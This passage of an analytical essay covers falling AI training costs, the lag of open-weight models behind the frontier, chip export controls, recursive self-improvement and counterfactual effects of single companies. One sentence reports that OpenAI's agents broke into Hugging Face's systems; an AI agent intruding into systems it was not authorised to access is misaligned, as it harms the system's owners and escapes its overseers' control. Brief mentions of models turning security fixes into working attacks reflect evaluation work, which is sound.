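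| Years after the first run | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

A university or start-up with $1 million to spend would have to wait a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one.

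Good evidence supports the threefold rate. Mosaic's claim implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Pilz and colleagues also report that the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Costs like these fall because chips get cheaper and methods improve. Computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these changes would reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. With the same improvement in chips, the cost would fall by a factor of about four a year.

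The evidence for the sixfold rate is weaker and comes from comparing particular models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates how much compute went into each model and combines its results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its estimates, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took less than a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Compute therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and cost by a factor of about four if chips kept getting cheaper at their previous pace. But DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 and the original GPT-4 scored 126, so the cost of equalling GPT-4 must have fallen faster than this. A sixfold rate is therefore plausible, but it may be too high as a general rate, because DeepSeek-V3 was unusually efficient and GPT-4's developer had to work out its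 own methods.

Followers save effort partly because they don't have to repeat the leader's failures. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. Most of that time went on ideas that didn't work, which anyone who copies the winning version can skip.

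### Why cheaper training doesn't remove the lead

Cheaper training might seem to favour the followers, but Pilz and colleagues argue that it helps the leaders as well. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h gives the amount of calculation that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that the calculation produces. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. A given performance then costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also produces a better model, which they call the performance effect.

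Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run, a follower spends $10 million, and the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year. After about two years and one month, the follower can train the leader's original model. By then, $100 million buys as much training as $1 billion did at the start, so the leader can still afford ten times as much training as the follower. If the leader triples its spending every year while the follower's stays the same, the leader will have 90 times the follower's budget after two years. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others.

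An old capability can therefore spread widely while the same few companies keep reaching new ones first. Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will probably also appear first in the largest developers' models, which gives society some time to prepare before others have them. These developers could use that time to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This would work less well in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

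A leading developer's technical advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget barely improves accuracy. But a leader may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, and in fields such as financial trading, a small advantage may be enough to win most of the rewards.

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, but that cannot fully explain how close the followers are. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a capability score of 150, and gives Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, a score of 148. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the compute, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a reduction that large would have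 taken more than two years, and even at sixfold it would have taken about 16 months. Either Moonshot had some other advantage, or the scores overstate how capable its model is.

One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results of a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3. In a joint British and American evaluation, K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, but far behind the best American models. A model trained on other models' answers might well be weak at tasks those models often refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the results could also have other causes, such as a shortage of chips for training on long tasks.

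### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers can't always tell when one developer caught up with another, because companies don't announce every model they train. Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone can test them from the day they're released. The usual measure of their lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a level of performance and the first open-weight model to match it.

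For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark results.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two later reports also estimate how far open-weight models lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026)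 uses an index of general performance.

| Estimate | What it covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open-weight model must score higher |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best open-weight model, 177 for the best American one |

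It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so open-weight models gained ground on its tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for general capability rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, and put the lag at about 4.4 months. It also estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but neither has lasted long enough to justify much confidence in that forecast.

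The estimates also depend on when researchers measure the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. If a model is 64 days behind at release and stays the best open-weight model for 100 days, its lag over that period averages 114 days.

Followers can also appear closer when progress at the frontier pauses. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that this model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both findings can be right, because closed models improved rather slowly for much of that time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that every benchmark reflects the period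 in which it was made, so a single set of tests is a poor guide to the gap over several years.

Most of the known biases make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that the leading closed-model companies don't always release their best models. AISI's tests may instead overstate the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. The true lag seems likely to be between three months and a year, and it probably varies by field.

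Open-weight models are also often much cheaper to run. By AISI's estimates, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### DeepSeek and the limits on chips

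In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret and hid most of the reasoning from users. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities, and described how it was trained. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up on WeirdML. Moonshot announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1.

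This spread is roughly what we would expect if developers follow a shared trajectory. DeepSeek and Moonshot already had strong language models and the skill to train them, and OpenAI's success showed that teaching such models to reason was worth the effort. Neither company needed OpenAI's paper or weights. But the trajectory doesn't explain why DeepSeek gave its model away, or why it had to work with slower chips than its American rivals.

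The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The US government banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, and has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

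Many people took R1 as evidence that export controls had failed. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips rather than money. Both views may be partly right. If controls make compute k times as expensive for a developer, and the cost of a fixed capability falls r-fold a year, they delay that capability by

log k / log r years

If the controls triple a developer's costs (k = 3), they delay it by one year when costs fall threefold a year and by about seven months when costs fall sixfold. The delay is shorter when progress is faster, and the controls can't permanently keep a given capability from the developer. But a developer paying three times as much will still have less compute than its rivals for every new model, and fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

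The lags provide little evidence about how well the controls have worked. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under the controls, but they might have been closer or ahead without them.

### Who decides whether a capability becomes public

The open-weight lag depends heavily on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier, the lag could have been almost twice as long, even if everyone's knowledge of how to build models had been the same. Alibaba, by contrast, published the weights of many of its earlier Qwen models, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, as closed.

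Developers can also release a model in stages. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October it was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In tests published later that month, Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

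American companies restrict access for longer. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its flagship with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified. Such programmes aim to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports some evidence that this helps. Thirteen large firms with early access to an Anthropic model disclosed about 120% more software flaws than would be expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese firms. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably fairer, put the gain at only about 40%.

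Restricting one model doesn't stop another developer from releasing a similar one. Mediafax reports that in simulated break-ins run by the evaluation company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

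Unlike other decisions about access, publishing weights can't be reversed. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards, whereas anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. AISI also stresses the benefits of open-weight models, which let users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The White House's voluntary safety reviews may leave out the releases that are hardest to reverse, since the article says they cover certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones.

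### Could a lead start to compound?

Followers have kept up partly because they improve about as fast as the leaders. This could change if AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI, because the developer with the best model would then have an advantage in building the next one. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, describes a move from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that sometimes write entire files.

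*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists including Tom Cunningham of METR, works through a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists say they want to know whether to expect capabilities to improve faster than they have over the past five years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the answer as a contest between the faster research that better AI allows and the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

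A simple equation shows what this would mean for a lead. Let A be the efficiency of a developer's methods, and suppose that

dA/dt = cA^θ

where c is a constant and θ sums up the two forces. When θ is 1, progress is exponential. When θ is below 1, the growing difficulty of research gradually slows the percentage rate of improvement, and when θ is above 1, that rate keeps rising.

Now suppose that a follower takes exactly the same path four months later. Its lag stays at four months whatever the value of θ, but the advantage that four months confers can change a great deal. With θ below 1, the leader's methods become only slightly more efficient than the follower's. With θ at 1, the ratio between them stays the same, and with θ above 1 it grows. If θ is 2, the equation has the solution

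A = 1 / (c(T − t))

where T is the date at which progress would become infinite. Twelve months before T, the leader's methods are 1.33 times as efficient as the follower's. Four months before T they are twice as efficient, and one month before it they are five times as efficient. Limits on chips, energy and the time that experiments take would slow any real developer before it reached T, but a leader could gain a large advantage well before then.

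The lag itself would grow only if the leader had something that the follower could not have a few months later. The leader might keep its best research model for internal use, or spend its profits on chips that others then could not buy. Selling the model would help rivals catch up, since they could use it for their own research. Papers, departing staff and published weights would also help them, as they do now.

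*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The paper responds to several researchers' observation that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that remains true, developers who get their robots slightly later can pick the same apples, so the leader gains little lasting advantage. The leader would gain much more from a robot that could reach apples that people can't.

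In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents made only small contributions. Each of the six models started from a version that people had already improved many times, so most of the easy gains were gone. The test used a record from March 2026 and is weak evidence about models that have come out since.

If leads were compounding, the gap in capability between closed and open-weight models should be widening, even if the lag in months stayed the same. Epoch AI measured an average gap of about 7 points on its index up to October 2025 and 8 points in the first five months of 2026. Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on 1 September. These figures show no sign of compounding so far, but they cover only publicly available models. A company that kept its best model for its own research could build a large lead before the lead appeared in such comparisons.

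## Does it matter who builds AI?

Public models also give a rough idea of how much AI progress depends on any one company. Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it. That was the first of 17 lead changes by June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Meanwhile, the highest score rose from 126 to 162.

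In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, a new model took the lead 17 times, always within months of the last. This suggests that the companies are replaceable, but the lead passed from one company to another in only nine of those cases, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook its own earlier model, and it held the lead for about 80% of the time. The lead has continued to change hands since, and Globaia, which charts the same index, has counted 12 exchanges between companies.

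A better guide to what OpenAI's absence would have cost is how long other companies took to match its records.

| OpenAI's record | Released | First model from another company to score as high | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
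| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

OpenAI set 12 records after GPT-4, including five that the table leaves out. Rivals took a median of about three and a half months to match them. Tiny differences in score can change these numbers greatly. For example, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, and that gap is well inside the margin of error.

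Three and a half months could be too low or too high an estimate of how far behind AI would be without OpenAI. Rivals had OpenAI's example to follow, as they did with GPT-3, so they might have been slower without it. They might also have been faster, because OpenAI's researchers, chips and investors would have gone elsewhere.

Companies also choose when to release a model. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. The companies may be that close in development, or some of them may hold finished models back until a rival releases one.

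The index hides some differences between companies. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score. If one company were far ahead of the others at a single kind of task, its disappearance would hardly affect the curve. The curve also shows only the best model's score at each date, so one company can stall without any visible effect as long as another is improving.

Replacing a whole country's companies would take longer than replacing one company. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Without the American companies, progress would probably have been delayed by more than seven months, since Chinese developers learned a good deal from them.

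### Were reasoning models due anyway?

AI progress has sped up at least once, at about the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models from September 2024. The new trend also began almost 5 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. If progress had followed one straight line throughout, it would be hard to argue that any single decision had mattered much.

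Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. One of the three was METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In January 2026 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

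A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20%, though at the pace METR estimates, that is only about a month of progress. A more serious problem is that METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that length. So although the measure can show that progress sped up after 2024, it can't show whether the faster pace has continued.

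The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by trial and error. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. The date is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the capabilities index to April 2024, five months before anyone had released a reasoning model, and the acceleration in METR's horizon to October. Several things changed in those months, including how much computing power companies used to answer each question.

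Still, reasoning models are the most likely cause, and OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 followed about four months later, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came a day after R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 165 days after o1-preview. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers were training every major general-purpose model to reason this way.

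Some of the rivals had started before they saw o1-preview. Google researchers showed in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published the training method it later used for R1. But the rivals also knew something of OpenAI's work, because journalists had been reporting on its secret reasoning project since November 2023.

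If OpenAI had never built o1 and its rivals had still released their models on the same dates, the faster trend would have started about four months later, and the top score would have been about 5 points lower at any date. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. Because progress was so fast, even a four-month delay would have roughly halved the length of task that the best models could manage at each date.

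A four-month delay is probably near the bottom of the plausible range, since rivals would have had neither the rumours nor the proof that the approach worked. An upper limit is harder to set, but more than two years seems unlikely because DeepSeek and Google were already working on the ingredients. Even ordinary models would have reached o1-preview's score fairly soon, since a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Epoch AI doesn't class as a reasoning model matched it in February 2025. The loss in performance would have come later, as the two trends diverged by about 8 points a year.

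### What one team adds to a race

A simple model shows how the number of competitors affects the importance of each. Suppose that several teams are working on the same problem independently, and that each would need five years on average. Suppose also that a team's chance of succeeding in the next month is always the same, however long it has been trying. The time each team needs then follows an exponential distribution. The probability that none of n teams has succeeded after t years is

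P = e^(−nt/5)

and the average wait for the first success is 5/n years. Without one of the teams, the wait grows by

5/(n − 1) − 5/n = 5/(n(n − 1)) years

| Number of teams | Average wait for the first success | Average wait with one team fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years 6 months | 5 years | 2 years 6 months |
| 3 | 1 year 8 months | 2 years 6 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 1 year | 1 year 3 months | 3 months |
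| 10 | 6 months | Just under 7 months | 20 days |

With five teams, removing one before the race delays success by three months on average, but this average includes the four races in five that another team would have won anyway. If we already know that a particular team won, the expected delay without it is 15 months, because none of the other four has succeeded and the average wait until one of them does is still 5/4 years. The three-month figure is the relevant one for a researcher deciding whether to join a team, while a historian asking what the winner contributed should use the 15-month figure.

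Real teams are seldom independent, and this can make each of them matter less or more. Each matters less when all of them are waiting for the same thing. Suppose that all five have to wait four years for fast enough chips, after which each needs one year on average. The first success then comes after 4.2 years, or 4.25 years with one team fewer, so losing a team causes a delay of only 18 days.

If four of the five teams use the same method and would all succeed at the same moment, they count as one team. Removing any one of the four causes no delay, but removing the team that uses a different method delays success by two and a half years, just as in a race between two teams. A field can therefore have many competitors and still depend heavily on one team with an unusual approach.

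Teams also affect one another's speed. If the other four would work half as fast without the fifth team's published results, they would need two and a half years instead of one. If the fifth team's staff instead joined the other four and worked just as well there, there might be no delay. AI companies publish less than they used to and constantly lose staff to each other, but we don't know which effect is larger for them.

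### Four turning points in AI

The best-known case is AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but its makers had close rivals. A year earlier, Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, had trained similar networks on graphics chips. One of these misread 0.54% of German traffic signs in a contest where people misread 1.16%. By 2012, Microsoft, Google and IBM were also using neural networks with many layers to recognise speech.

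The Lugano group therefore had the method before AlexNet, but had not shown it on the contest that most computer-vision researchers followed. Without AlexNet, someone would probably have done so within a year or two. The speech groups are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because they had learned from Geoffrey Hinton's group, which also built AlexNet. They would still have existed if AlexNet had not been built in 2012, but if Hinton had left the field in 1980, several of AlexNet's rivals, though not the Lugano group, might never have emerged.

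The transformer also had close precursors. Researchers in Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014. In May 2017, a month before Google's paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system that combined attention with convolutional layers and could process a whole sentence in parallel during training. Google's researchers went further by dropping both recurrence and convolution. So many people were trying to speed up the same kind of program that someone else would probably have tried this within a year or two.

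Publishing the transformer was a separate decision from inventing it. Drago argues that Google gave up profit by publishing and helped speed up AI before it was economically viable. OpenAI was still training a recurrent network to predict text in April 2017, and released its first GPT, a transformer, a year after Google's paper. Going by small-scale measurements from Gundlach and colleagues, other developers would have needed 8 to 29 times as much compute for the same accuracy if Google had kept the design secret and nobody had found a substitute. The cost of a given capability falls threefold a year, so making up that difference would take two to three years. The true delay was probably shorter, because Facebook's own design was public and Google's researchers could have taken the transformer to a new employer.

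OpenAI's bet on scale is the strongest of the four cases for one company's influence, because OpenAI went much further than others who had the same idea. In December 2017, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published evidence that a network's error falls predictably with more training data, two years before OpenAI published its better-known formulas. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 came three months later and was ten times the size of Microsoft's model.

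The largest models from other companies were doubling in size about every six months. At that pace, one of them would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in about October 2021, some 17 months after OpenAI did. This estimate rests on only two models, and Nvidia designed one of them as a larger version of OpenAI's GPT-2, so growth might have been slower without OpenAI. But DeepMind finished training Gopher within about seven months of the GPT-3 paper, which suggests that at least one rival already had most of what it needed to build a model of that size. A fair guess seems to be that without OpenAI such a model would have arrived one to two years later, though a three-year delay is hard to rule out.

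Chatbots like ChatGPT were possible without OpenAI. By the time the company released ChatGPT in November 2022, several others had comparable chatbots. Google had announced one called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the general public. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and chosen not to release it. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google engineers, had opened its own chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT.

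OpenAI made ChatGPT, a good general-purpose chatbot, free to the public, and the response surprised even its own staff. Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots to the public less than four months later, in March 2023, but ChatGPT's success had given them a reason to hurry. Character.AI's earlier launch didn't set off a comparable boom, so we can't assume the next public chatbot would have. But even without ChatGPT, OpenAI would surely have released GPT-4 in some form, because it had already trained the model. The investment boom might have started several months later, or perhaps a year or two later if companies had remained cautious.

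Drago concludes from choices like these, including the founding of OpenAI as a nonprofit, that AI is now decades closer to general intelligence than it would have been. The four cases don't support so large a figure, because the longest plausible delays add up to no more than about ten years, even if none of them overlapped. The delays would have overlapped, since chips kept improving for other reasons and a field that started late could have caught up faster.

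Drago also points out that experts' forecasts of the time left until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But such forecasts can shrink without anyone having sped AI up, because experts may have learned that the problem was easier than they had thought.

By contrast, Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to do it. This fits the cases fairly well as an account of the technology's arrival. But the rivals in each case shared most of their background, as simultaneous inventors usually do, so the cases are weak evidence about what would have happened if the whole field had been interested in something else.

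### When a leading scientist dies

These delays are informed guesses about a history that happened only once. Economists have better evidence from other sciences, where they can study what happens after a researcher dies unexpectedly, since such deaths are usually unrelated to the state of the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified nearly 13,000 eminent life scientists in the United States, of whom 452 died while still active in research. They compared the narrow fields in which those 452 had worked with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

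After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about a fifth fewer papers in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and because there were many more of them, this roughly made up for the loss. The newcomers often came from other fields and drew on different earlier work. Their papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited.

So even the most eminent scientists were replaceable in terms of the amount of research, but the research that followed differed from what they and their circles had been doing. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the scientists had used control over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader, especially one whose collaborators formed a close group.

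This study is the best causal evidence on the question, and it suggests that a leader affects the direction of a field more than its pace. That supports neither the view that individuals hardly matter nor the view that progress depends on them. A similar effect is plausible in AI, where a few admired laboratories influence what thousands of others try. But the scientists were 61 on average when they died, and most had already done the work that made them famous, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had never entered the field.

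After a colleague dies, close collaborators do worse than the field as a whole. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the deaths of 112 leading life scientists and found that their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss can be larger for firms. Becker and Hvide (2013), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs and found large and lasting damage to their companies' performance. A founder can therefore be vital to a company that its industry could do without.

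Where talented people work also matters to countries. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments whose buildings the Allies bombed. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still publishing less decades later. Some of the dismissed scientists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) estimated that patenting there rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields of chemistry. Chemistry went on without the German departments, but much more of it was now done in America.

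### What a small lead can decide

A researcher can be worth far more to an employer than they add to the field, so the large sums AI companies offer don't show that a few people are irreplaceable. Drago mentions a billion-dollar offer from Meta to one researcher, who turned it down. If three companies are months apart and customers prefer the best model, someone who moves one company ahead by a few weeks may earn it billions, even though customers would otherwise have had an equally good model a few weeks later.

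The telephone shows how little time may separate the winner from everyone else. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical designs on the same day. As Barnett and colleagues recount, the patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Without Bell, the world would have had the telephone at about the same time. But Bell received the patent, and the company that grew out of it dominated American telephony for most of the next century.

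The company that builds a leading AI model decides who has access to it, which requests it should refuse, and how much to test it before release. No capability index measures these decisions. Two companies could reach the same score in the same week and make opposite choices on all of them.

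## Can governments redirect or give up a technology?

Governments can influence every company in an industry at once, because they can tax one kind of product, buy another and ban a third. Economists explain the effect of taxes and purchases with the theory of directed technical change. In this theory, companies do the research they expect to be most profitable, and profit depends on how much they could sell and how much they already know. Both are usually greater for the established technology. But a temporary policy can have lasting effects, because researchers who move to a new technology build up knowledge that makes it worth continuing after the policy ends.

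Suppose that accumulated knowledge about petrol cars is 100 and about electric cars is 60. All research goes to the technology with the higher return, the return is proportional to knowledge, and a year of research adds 10% to that technology's knowledge. Without a policy, researchers work on petrol cars forever. If a subsidy multiplies the return on electric research by 1.7, they switch, because 60 × 1.7 = 102. The government can stop paying after n years, once

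60 × 1.1^n > 100

which takes six years. If it waits ten years before acting, petrol knowledge will have grown to 259, and the subsidy will have to multiply returns by more than four and last for 16 years.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) reached similar conclusions with a model of a whole economy. If clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can be enough to redirect research, and delaying them makes the eventual transition longer. If people need both technologies, neglecting one makes it scarce and valuable, which draws researchers back to it. An earlier version of the paper also found that, with close enough substitutes, regulation in rich countries alone might prevent an environmental disaster, so redirecting a technology doesn't always require every country to agree.

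### What carmakers patented

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They classed patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. To leave out trivial inventions, they included only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, leaving 18,652 dirty and 6,419 clean patents from 1978 to 2005.

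Aghion and colleagues used fuel prices as a stand-in for a carbon tax, since fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes. Each carmaker depends on some countries more than others, so they calculated a separate fuel price for each of 3,412 companies and individual inventors, based on where each had sought patents before 1986. They then compared these prices with patents from 1986 to 2005. In their equation, the expected number of new patents is proportional to each factor raised to the power listed in the table below.

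| Factor | Clean patents | Engine patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| The company's own past clean patents | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| The company's own past engine patents | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Other companies' clean patents in the countries where its inventors work | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Other companies' engine patents in those countries | −0.17 | 0.15 |

A 10% higher fuel price was therefore associated with about 10% more clean patents and 5 to 6% fewer engine patents. Companies' past work also strongly influenced what they patented. A company with ten times as large a stock of engine patents as another would file about 3.6 times as many new engine patents (10^0.56 ≈ 3.6), but only 1.4 times as many clean ones.

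Aghion and colleagues used these estimates to simulate the years up to 2030. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, clean knowledge caught up with engine knowledge only well after 2030. With a permanent 40% price increase, it caught up in 2020. Companies were already filing 60% as many clean patents as engine patents by 2005, so the increase would make the yearly numbers roughly equal at once. It took the remaining years to make up for decades of earlier engine research. The same increase achieved much less when the simulation ignored the influence of past patents on new ones, because path dependence holds back a new direction at first but reinforces it later.

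There is stronger evidence that higher fuel prices discourage engine patents than that they encourage patents on alternatives. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes instead of total fuel prices, higher taxes reduced engine patents under all three of their statistical methods, but only one method showed a clear rise in clean patents. They found no clear effect from emission standards or, to their surprise, from research subsidies. The study covers a choice between technologies that already existed, so it provides little evidence on whether a tax can lead to the invention of a new alternative.

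### Wartime research and solar power

The largest sudden increase in research funding in American history came during the Second World War. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced more than 2,200 contracts that a temporary agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, gave to companies and universities between 1940 and 1945. The contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices, paid for work on radar, rockets, penicillin and much else. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

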